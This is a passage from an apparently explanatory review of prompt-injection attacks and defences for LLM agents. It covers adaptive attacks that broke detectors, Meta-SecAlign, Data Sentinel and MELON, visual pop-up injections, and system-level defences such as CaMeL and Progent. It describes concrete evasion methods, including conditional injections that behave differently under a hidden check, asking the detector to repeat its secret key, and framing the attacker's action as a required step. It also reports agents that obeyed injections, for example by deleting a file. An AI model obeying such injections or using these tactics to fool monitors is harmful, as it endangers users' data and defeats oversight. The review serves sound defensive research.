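Hofer and colleagues call the injections that worked on GPT-5 exploitative because they used the user's task instead of trying to cancel it. One kind imitated a document the agent expected to find, such as a bill. GPT-5 remarked that the account number on one fake bill looked odd and asked for confirmation, but it still included the attacker's details in its plan. The other kind presented the attacker's action as a required first step. In one example, the agent deleted a file because the injected text made this a condition for adding the user's event to the calendar.

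Hofer and colleagues give no counts for the two kinds, and they had few successes on GPT-5 to examine. The contrast is still informative because none of the three explanations covers both kinds.

Role confusion explains coercive injections well, since they imitate a voice that the model has learned to obey. GPT-5 may resist them because it has memorised demands to drop the current task, which are the most familiar form of attack. Chat experiments by Ye and colleagues offer some support for this. Models in the GPT-5 family refused nearly all harmful requests in plain form, but complied with between 17% and 52% of them when fake reasoning was added. GPT-5 can apparently still mistake a passage's source when the wording is unfamiliar.

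An exploitative injection can work without that mistake. The agent can identify a false bill as tool output and still act on it, because the user asked about the bill. Attention doesn't obviously help, since the agent is supposed to attend to the bill. A high separation score wouldn't protect the agent either, because the probes in that test are never relevant to the task.

A better account is probably that a stronger agent considers whether an action serves what the user wants, and an exploitative injection gives it a false reason to think the action does. AdapTools succeeded more often when it chose a tool that suited the user's task, which fits this account. But the account has no measure comparable to Userness, and Hofer and colleagues arrived at their two kinds by sorting existing attacks. Someone could test the account by keeping the attacker's action fixed, varying how relevant the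 surrounding text makes it look, and checking whether rated relevance predicts success.

### What theory says about filtering

The explanations so far concern the model. A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and filter injections out of its input. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can't always work.

Their theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of writing adversarial prompts for it that produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can encrypt quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing time. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in 1996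 that requires squaring a number repeatedly, which they assumed nobody could do in parallel.

The proof hides such a puzzle in the choice of words. An ordinary message can open with "Hi" or "Hello", and that choice can carry one binary digit. A long message has many such choices. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle, turns the puzzle into digits that look random, and uses them to make every choice in an otherwise innocent prompt. The innocent prompts have to be varied because a source that always produced the same sentence would leave no room for the digits. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, spends the time needed to open the puzzle, and follows the instruction. A filter with less time can't distinguish the prompt from a normal message, because doing so would mean breaking the puzzle.

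The model in the proof is built to do all this, but ordinary language models don't solve cryptographic puzzles when they read input such as a calendar entry. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often become real ones, such as the flaw that let a thief take more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) has already applied the idea to filters in commercial use.

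The theorem also depends on the filter being weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by asking why anyone who trusted an equally powerful filter would still use the untrusted model. They also prove versions for any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation. In those versions, however, the model has its own key, which it either shares secretly with the attacker or makes public.

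The paper concludes that filters outside the model can't make it safe, but it proves only that some models can't be protected this way. The theorem doesn't show that a filter must fail on GPT-5, or how often a real attacker would get past one.

This result is even less informative about agents. Ball and colleagues study harmful text that a malicious user requests. The hiding trick would probably work in a calendar entry too, because the proof depends on how much the filter can compute, not on who wrote the text. But an injection does its damage through a tool call, and software can inspect that call without understanding the text that led to it. Their second theorem, about filters on a model's output, covers cases where harm is hard to recognise, and they note that filtering is trivial otherwise. Software can easily check whether an email is going to an address the user has approved.

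## What adaptive attacks did to model-level defences

The theorem about filters depends on a contrived model, but attackers have beaten real defences without any cryptography. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. All ten prompt injection defences are model-level, meaning they rely on a model to resist or recognise injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

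For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to break it. They used their evolutionary search against eight of the ten, on the same 80 AgentDojo pairs as for the undefended models. They used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the other two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, whose designers had tested them on single prompts without tools. This attacker made five attempts per session and received the output and a score after each one. It also had the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

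The table covers seven defences that a developer can add to any model. The Gemini columns are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the utility figures are for runs with no attack:

| Defence | Utility, Gemini | Fixed template, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
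| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

### Reminding the model of its task

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to give that text extra attention. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so the question about the guest list would appear before and after the calendar entry. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants.

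Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as rarely as 1% of the time, while their search succeeded over 95% of the time. The 1% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, a model that already limited the same fixed attack template to a 5% success rate on its own. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

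The search got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before answering the user. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's question, but this doesn't protect an agent that treats the injected action as necessary for answering it. The exploitative injections that worked on GPT-5 used the same approach.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the 95%. The search broke 47% of pairs with Spotlighting and 75% without a defence, a difference of about 22 pairs. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting adds no robustness, and they expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They may be right, but they ran only one search per pair and found that results vary a lot between runs, so their data don't show whether Spotlighting helped this model.

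*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of attack. The study tested eight defences on 100 InjecAgent cases, using a gradient attack adapted to each defence. The attacks assumed white-box access to both the agent and the defence, and the agents ran on small models, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the cases.

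Three of the eight defences were prompts: a warning about injections, delimiters around tool results, and a repeated user request. Repeating the request gave the best protection of the three on Vicuna, but the attack success rate was low partly because the agent produced more invalid output, such as malformed tool calls. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

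### Training against known attacks

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign change the model itself. As *LocalAlign* (2026) summarises them, StruQ uses reserved tokens to separate trusted commands from untrusted data and trains the model to follow only the commands. Meta-SecAlign uses preference optimisation. Given an input that contains an injection, it trains the model to make a response that answers the user more likely relative to one that obeys the attacker. The training also varies where the injection appears, so that the model can't learn to distrust only one position.

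StruQ tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The trained attacker used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case, usually by writing text that resembled a system prompt inside the part of the input that StruQ had taught the model to treat as data. This agrees with the finding that models judge who is speaking partly by style. The attacker also learned to raise its score without a real attack, by repeating the phrase many times until the model echoed it. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

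Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. The training still had some effect. The template's success rate was 5% on Meta-SecAlign, against 35% on the Llama model it was made from, and the search needed a median of 37 queries to succeed instead of 14. That difference would matter to an attacker who can make only a few attempts.

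Both defences assume that a model trained on a set of known injections will resist unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that this assumption failed for image classifiers, where only training against attacks recomputed at every training step gave real robustness. Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness on a smaller scale when they fine-tuned Vicuna on injections that it had resisted. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the original attacks from 56% to 12%, but a gradient search then raised it above 50%. Many of the attacks that still failed did so at the second step of data theft, because the search had optimised only the agent's first response.

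Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoDeL* that models trained on a fixed set of explicit injections learn the surface features of those injections but not the difference between serving the user and obeying someone else. Such a model fails when the attacker works the request into a plausible series of steps and delays it for several turns.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) ran 2,002 AgentDojo episodes in which an injected instruction could stay inactive until a later user message triggered it. Meta-SecAlign-70B never obeyed an injection in the turn when it read it, but in 11.8% of episodes it carried out the attacker's instruction one turn later. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the newest message was a harmless one from the user. The attack needed no search because it used a situation missing from Meta-SecAlign's training, which had covered only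 single turns.

### Two figures for Meta-SecAlign

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report that AutoInject, which trains a small model to write injections, succeeded in 21.88% of cases on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The evolutionary search reached 96% on the same model. Chance can't explain the gap, since the lower figure is 7 successes out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 39%.

Both studies count a pair as broken if any attempt works, but little else about them matches:

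| | Evolutionary search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Task pairs | 80, without Banking | 32, chosen as the hardest in all four domains |
| Utility with no attack | 73%, on all user tasks | 37.5%, on the chosen tasks |
| Queries per pair | Up to 800 | Up to 260 |
| Attacker model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters |
| What it writes | The whole injection | Up to 30 tokens after a fixed template |
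| What it learns from | The agent's output and a critic's score | Success or failure, and a comparison score |
| Attack success rate | 96% | 21.88% |

The larger budget probably explains little. Half of the evolutionary search's successes came within 37 queries, so it would have lost few pairs under a limit of 260.

The choice of tasks matters more. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr used the last two user tasks and the last four injection tasks in each domain because they understood AgentDojo to order its tasks by difficulty. The agent completed only 37.5% of these user tasks without an attack. An agent that struggles with a user's task may never open the email that contains the injection, and it may also fail to complete the attacker's task.

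AutoInject also had a disadvantage specific to this defence, because Meta-SecAlign is trained to resist handwritten templates like the one AutoInject builds on. On these 32 pairs, five of the six templates never worked and the sixth worked once. AutoInject had 30 tokens to make such a template succeed, while Gemini could drop any approach that failed and write something else.

The last difference is that AutoInject never sees the agent's output. The rebuilt evolutionary search lost to AutoInject on GPT-5-nano, but this result can't show how much that difference matters, because the rebuilt search also had a weaker attacker model and a smaller budget than the original. Running both attacks on the same 80 pairs would at least remove the effect of the tasks.

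Each percentage is the minimum share of certain tasks that an attacker with certain resources can break, and a better attack can only raise it. The two results are therefore compatible, and 21.88% was never good evidence that Meta-SecAlign was secure. Success rates against the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version also depend on the attack. Across the 13 sets of document tasks that Yin and colleagues used, single attempts by TAP succeeded 11% of the time and those by PAIR 16%, while their own trained attacker, PISmith, reached 87%.

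The test format can also affect the measured attack success rate. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B on 100 InjecAgent cases with simple injections, placing only the tool result in the untrusted part of the input. The attack success rate was 5%, compared with 16% for the undefended Llama. The test code used by SecAlign's designers also puts the tool descriptions in the untrusted part, which makes it harder for the model to call any tool. A low attack success rate in that format may therefore partly reflect the model's difficulty calling tools.

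All these differences also affect comparisons across studies. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a new way of training models against attacks, plots the utility and adaptive attack success rate of many models on one chart. Some of the points come from other studies, which used different AgentDojo tasks and different budgets. The paper states this, but a reader who looks only at the chart could easily mistake a gap between two models for a difference in robustness.

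### Detectors

The detectors Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. Google hasn't published the design of its detector, Model Armor. Detectors appeal to developers because they can be added without changing the agent's own model.

The search by Nasr and colleagues, guided by the detector's confidence score, broke at least 90% of the pairs on Gemini when Protect AI, PromptGuard or Model Armor protected them, and 71% when PIGuard did. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes about a required procedure, contrary to the assumption that injections look different from legitimate text. A detector can't identify the procedure as false from the note alone, and flagging every such note would block a good deal of ordinary mail.

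PIGuard's better result came at a high price, since Gemini completed only 39% of user tasks with it, compared with 74% without. Protect AI reduced utility just as much and offered less protection. (It also blanked out some of the secrets that the attacker was meant to steal, so Nasr and colleagues left those cases out of its results.)

Zhan and colleagues had already broken the Protect AI detector with a different method. They added a term to GCG's loss that rewards text the detector classifies as harmless. Because the detector and the agent use different tokenisers, they alternated between optimising the text to evade the detector and optimising it to steer the agent. On the Vicuna agent, the detector flagged 61% of the original attacks and 1% of the optimised ones. They also tested a defence that prompts the agent's own model to classify whether a tool result contains an attack. On Llama,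 this caught 72% of the original attacks and none of the optimised ones.

A filter for improbable text flagged 65% of the strings that plain GCG produced. When Zhan and colleagues switched to AutoDAN, a gradient method that builds readable text from left to right, the filter flagged only 1%. It caught none of the original handwritten injections, because they were ordinary sentences.

### Hidden checks

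Other defences run a test that the attacker supposedly can't foresee. Data Sentinel gives a detection model a random string of letters, the key, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, which comes from the calendar or email. If the reply lacks the key, something in the text must have distracted the model, and Data Sentinel flags the text. The detection model was deliberately made easy to distract, so that an injection would cause it to omit the key. The Data Sentinel paper reports that the defence missed almost nothing, even against GCG and handwritten attacks adapted to it.

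Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a flaw in the design. The key is secret, but it sits in the same prompt as the injection, where the detection model can read it. An injection can therefore tell the model to repeat whatever key it was given. They write the chance that the defence misses such an attack as

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

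where $\varepsilon_1$ is the probability that the detection model ignores the injection and repeats the key as the defender asked, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the probability that it obeys the injection. An ordinary injection escapes only in the first case. One that asks for the key escapes in both.

Suppose $\varepsilon_1$ is 20% and $\varepsilon_2$ is 60% before training. Training the model to be more distractible might change these to 1% and 95%. The defence would then miss 1% of ordinary injections instead of 20%, which looks like a success, but it would miss 96% of the new kind instead of 80%.

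The real detector, Data Sentinel, behaved much like this. Choudhary and colleagues wrote a single conditional template by hand. It makes a model that has been told to repeat a key do so, and makes any other model carry out the attacker's task. They tried it with seven attacker tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, none of which involved tools. Data Sentinel flagged between 1% and 13% of the attacks for six of the tasks, and 53.5% for summarisation, probably because its designers had used that task in training. Fine-tuning had improved the detector by about one percentage point on older attacks but made it up to 88 points worse on the new one.

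Nasr and colleagues broke Data Sentinel differently. Their trained attacker had to turn a request for sentiment analysis into spam detection, or the reverse, without being detected. It failed at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final text redefined the user's task so that sentiment became a clue to whether a message was spam. The target model was over 80% accurate on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence, and the detector missed every case.

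MELON checks an agent's actions by running the agent twice, first on the user's real request and then on a request to summarise the tool results from the first run. Summarising shouldn't require sending an email, for example, so if the second run produces one of the same tool calls as the first, the instruction probably came from the tool results. MELON then raises an alarm. The method assumes that an injection will work whatever the user has asked.

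With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the search broke 76% of pairs without any information about MELON. It found injections that worked in the first run and failed in the second. That may have been easy, because an injection written to look like a step in the user's task no longer fits when the task is to write a summary. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon found a conditional injection that takes effect only if the model is not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. The attacks on Data Sentinel and MELON work in much the same way. A model reads the hidden test and the injection together, so the injection can include instructions to behave differently during the test.

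### Pop-ups with a hidden destination

Agents that browse the web also see how a page looks, so attackers can put their request in a picture or a pop-up. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against this. Earlier benchmarks used pop-ups that displayed the harmful request. The pop-ups in this one look like notices that people dismiss every day, such as a check that the visitor is human, an expired session, or an offer of price alerts. The harmful link is behind the button and doesn't appear on the screen.

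Each of two types of agent faced 180 pages, which combined ten imitation websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot and click on coordinates. Browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attack succeeds if, before any alarm is raised, the agent downloads the file, types into a false sign-in page, or grants a permission. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that reads images.

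The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works but has no access to its code or weights. A language model rewrites the pop-up's title, text and button label, and adjusts the background, using the defence's feedback after each attempt. It gets ten rounds at most, including the original page. Zhang and colleagues then ran each final page three more times, which avoids counting a lucky single success. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded:

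| Defence | Browser-use, fixed page | Browser-use, adapted | Computer-use, fixed page | Computer-use, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

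The adapted pages succeeded in about 92% of runs against both browser-use and computer-use agents, averaged over 11 defences for the former and 10 for the latter. Most of that success did not depend on adaptation, because most of the defences, including three prompts that warn the agent about injections, had hardly any effect on the fixed pages either. Several of these defences had reduced the success of openly harmful pop-ups to almost zero. Hiding the harmful purpose was enough to defeat them, because they look for harmful instructions on the screen and the pages contained none.

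Adaptation made a large difference in four cases, most clearly for SnapGuard. It had stopped most of the fixed pages, but nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which the plain borders of the test pages happened to trigger. Once the attacker could change the background, the protection largely disappeared. A test with only fixed pages would have ranked SnapGuard far above the other defences for a reason unrelated to the attack.

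DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, held up best on the browser-use agent. But it also raised alarms there in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, so part of its strength comes from flagging actions indiscriminately. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the WARD-2B detector on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate on the fixed pages fell to zero. But its false-alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

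The adapted pages also worked on agents they weren't optimised for. Pages that had worked on Qwen succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B with the same defences in place. They transferred between model families much better than GCG's strings did, perhaps because the pop-ups are plausible requests in plain English.

### Replies to the re-tests

Defenders can argue that a breakable defence may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks, but in their results only some detectors did so. PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed template completely on Gemini, but they reduced Gemini's utility by between 16 and 35 percentage points. PromptGuard and Model Armor let through nearly as many attacks as no defence at all.

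Defences can also increase the number of queries an attack needs. With PIGuard added to Meta-SecAlign, the search broke 64% of pairs and took a median of 93 queries when it succeeded. Few attackers need to send all those queries to the victim, because anyone can practise on their own account with the same assistant and send only the finished text. If an attacker did send each query as a real email, someone would probably notice.

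The tests favour the attacker, who knows the user's task, has hundreds of attempts and reads everything the agent writes, so the attack success rates overstate everyday risk. But these advantages can't explain all of the failures. The search succeeded in most cases against MELON even though the attacker didn't know MELON was in use, the handwritten template against Data Sentinel needed no optimisation, and the web-agent attack had only ten rounds.

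AgentDojo may also miss a useful kind of caution, because it has no user to answer an agent's questions. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before it acted. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation for sensitive operations could be an effective defence. Its value would depend on whether users read the request before approving it, which no automated benchmark measures.

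The strongest reply to adaptive attacks would be a defence that survives them. CoDeL follows the lesson from image classifiers by updating its attacker as the defending model changes. The attacker searches for injections that still get through, and favours those that the defender detects too late. The defender earns its reward both for resisting injections and for making progress on the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

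*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) probably makes the best-supported claim of 2026, because it covers six different adaptive attacks. Its method, RETA, trains a model to base its decisions on the user's task instead of on the retrieved text. A simulated attacker supplies the training examples and is rewarded for variety, measured by dictionary learning as in PIPETTE. Each of the six attacks succeeded in less than 10% of cases, and the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. The paper also reports that the models kept most of their utility.

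An average over the six attacks can understate the danger, because a real attacker may try all of them. With an average success rate of 2.92%, at least one attack could have succeeded on up to about 17.5% of cases, if no two attacks succeeded on the same case. Any overlap would lower that figure, at most down to the rate of the best single attack. Even 17.5% would be much lower than Meta-SecAlign's 96%, assuming the tests were equally hard.

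RETA's results call for caution, partly because all six attacks were black-box. The white-box algorithms in *Claudini* made Meta-SecAlign-70B print the attacker's word every time. The results also come from RETA's own designers, and Data Sentinel's designers had likewise included adaptive attacks in their tests. An independent team would need to try injections that make the attacker's action look like a necessary part of the user's task, since RETA instructs the model to judge everything by that task.

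## Defences that limit what the agent can do

RETA and the other model-level defences leave the final decision to a model, and an attacker can look for text that changes that decision. In a system-level defence, ordinary software determines whether a tool call runs. The assistant may still read the injection in the calendar entry and try to email the attacker, but the software blocks the email.

### Why some researchers stopped relying on the model

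In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection, which is to keep commands and data apart. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is "very possible" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, because a language model only predicts the next token.

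He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers should assume that anyone who can inject text can use every tool the model can reach, and should limit those tools with rules that don't depend on a language model. He passes on a simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation can't send email from the user's account, so a model that has read the invitation shouldn't be able to either. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

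Repeated attempts are another reason to place defences outside the model, because a fixed rule in software blocks the same actions however many times an attacker tries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

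### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A privileged model sees the user's request but never the untrusted text that tools return. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

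For the question about the guest list, the plan could have three steps:

1. Find the event on 26 May.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the guests' names from the entry.
3. Show the names to the user.

The injection reaches only the quarantined model, in step 2. Even if that model follows the injection, it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the list of guests. No step in the plan sends email, so the attacker's greeting is never sent.

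This separation isn't enough when the plan includes sending an email. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a private agenda to the event's organiser, whose address is in the calendar entry. An attacker who can write in the entry can supply a different address, and the plan will run as written but send the agenda to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Here the policy could block the email unless the recipient is already permitted to read the agenda.

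CaMeL guarantees that injected text can't add a step to the plan, and that data can't flow directly where the policy forbids. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the labels and policies are correct. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request breaks the first assumption. CaMeL also has side channels, which reveal private data indirectly, for example through whether a run stops with an error. It isn't designed to prevent false answers, so an attacker could still add a name to the guest list.

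According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. It also used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 67% for CaMeL, perhaps for a different model or version.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against a policy. (This is a different Shi from the lead author of Google's Gemini study.) The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

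The policy for the guest-list question could be one rule that allows a calendar search for 26 May. When the agent reads the injection and calls the email tool, no rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it. Progent then returns a message telling the agent to continue with the user's task, so the user can still get an answer.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. Some tasks need further permissions later. In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the agent learns that it has to post a message on Slack only after opening the email. The policy-writing model can therefore propose a new policy after a tool result, but by then it may have read an injection.

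Progent deals with this by comparing the two policies. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, checks whether the proposed policy $P'$ satisfies

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent applies a policy change automatically if the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. For example, Progent can restrict Slack messages to one recipient automatically, but needs approval to add the email tool. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It doesn't ensure that the first policy was right, or that whoever approves a change has understood it.

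On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent lowered the ASR from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. This setting is harsh, but it also removes the guarantee, because an injection can gain a permission by getting the policy-writing model to add it. The 1.0% therefore partly measures how well GPT-4o resisted injections. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed review.

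Progent is easier than CaMeL to add to an existing agent, but it doesn't track where a value came from. In the agenda example, Progent's policy-writing model might read the attacker's address in the calendar entry and propose a rule that allows email to that address. The solver would flag the new permission, but the user would have to notice that the address was wrong.

### A different search for the attacker

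Better wording can't help an attacker whose chosen action the software will never run. The attacker has to choose the action as well as the text. None of these papers writes the problem as a formula, but one version would be

$$\max_{x,\; a \,\in\, A(P) \cap H} \Pr[\,a \text{ runs} \mid x\,]$$

Here $x$ is the injection, $a$ is a tool call, and $H$ is the set of calls that would harm the user. If the policy allows no call in $H$, the attacker can't succeed through a single tool call, however good the search is. Otherwise, the attacker can aim for the harmful calls that the policy allows.

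Some harmful actions are hard to block because they look just like the user's task. Two of AgentDojo's travel injections are meant to make the agent choose a different, real hotel. Shi and colleagues left both out of their tests, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel's information could simply change it and fool a person too. That's reasonable, but Progent's 1.0% therefore doesn't cover a kind of attack that Progent isn't designed to stop.

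The risk also depends on how much the user leaves open. *AutoDojo* sorts requests into those that specify everything, those that leave details such as a payee to a document, and those that leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Fixed attacks against an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases of the first kind, 63.9% of the second and 87.5% of the third. With Progent, the rate was at most 11% for all three. For many of the open requests, Progent's policy allowed only tools that read data, which blocks the attacker but can also prevent the agent from completing the user's task.

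An attacker can also look for mistakes in the policy, such as a rule that is too broad or a label that marks a stranger's text as trusted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make errors when they write Progent policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead the policy-writing model to loosen them. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks got past Progent, and most of these involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. An attacker can also target the person who approves changes, especially after that person has approved many harmless ones.

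An attacker's third option is to influence what the agent tells the user, which neither CaMeL nor Progent is designed to prevent. Liu and colleagues' injections produced favourable verdicts on papers and résumés every time, without any tool calls. The attacker can succeed this way if a person acts on the verdict.

Part of this search could be more systematic than the search for wordings. Progent's rules are symbolic, so a solver could in principle check whether a policy permits a particular harmful call before anyone writes an injection. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, already does something similar for defenders. It turns a plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks it against rules, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds a violation, it returns a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. Some of these sequences are false alarms, because the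 diagram includes runs that can't happen. A tester can use the rest to choose which goals to attack, and can use the policy to rule out goals that will fail. The fourth criterion for a principled attack requires predictions of this kind, although the attacker still has to make the model take the permitted action.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, argue that researchers have tested system-level defences mainly on fixed attacks, the same method that made model-level defences look strong. In their abstract, they write that every such defence has been validated only in this way. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they note that Progent's designers had already tried adaptive attacks on the policy-writing model. Those attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, even with every expansion approved.

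Narisetty and colleagues then repeated this kind of test with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired each of the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo domains with every injection task in that domain, and ran each pair three times. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already authorised step, to try to get the policy-writing model to allow it.

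| Domain | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, fixed attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under fixed attack, no defence | Utility under fixed attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced the mean ASR to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the fixed one. These averages are based on few successful attacks. In Slack, the fixed attack succeeded in 13 of 120 trials and the adaptive attack in 5. In Banking, the fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 216 trials and the adaptive attack in 8. Workspace provides no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored every injection there even without it. With Progent, the agent needed about 15 times as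 many model calls per task.

Tailoring an attack to a defence doesn't by itself make the attack strong. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their template failed because the gentler wording meant to persuade the policy writer was less persuasive to the agent. An automated search could have looked for text that worked on both, as Nasr and colleagues did with agents and detectors. *RATION* (2026), which tests another system-level defence, also found that a hand-tailored attack did worse than the benchmark's fixed attacks. It suggests that the fixed attacks may be stronger because a search had already optimised them against another agent.

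Narisetty and colleagues call their result one data point. It covers one defence, one weak model and one template. They did not test an optimised white-box attack such as GCG, or an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, which they plan to study next. Their paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe builds its products on this type of defence.

AutoDojo is a somewhat stronger test, in which a language model rewrites injections over six rounds, knowing only how often each one succeeds. Against Progent on GPT-4o-mini it reached an ASR of 7.7%, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier attack given the same budget. Of the five defences that had held the fixed attack close to zero on that model, Progent was the only one against which AutoDojo made little progress. Its relative gain was larger against DRIFT, a system-level defence that also uses a language model to judge whether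 instructions conflict with the user's task, where it raised the ASR from 2.6% to 6.4%.

So far, Progent has held up much better than the model-level defences. But all these tests gave the attacker a fixed goal, and most of those goals need an action that a good policy forbids. A harder test would let the attacker read the policy and choose a goal based on it.

### Guarantees and useful agents

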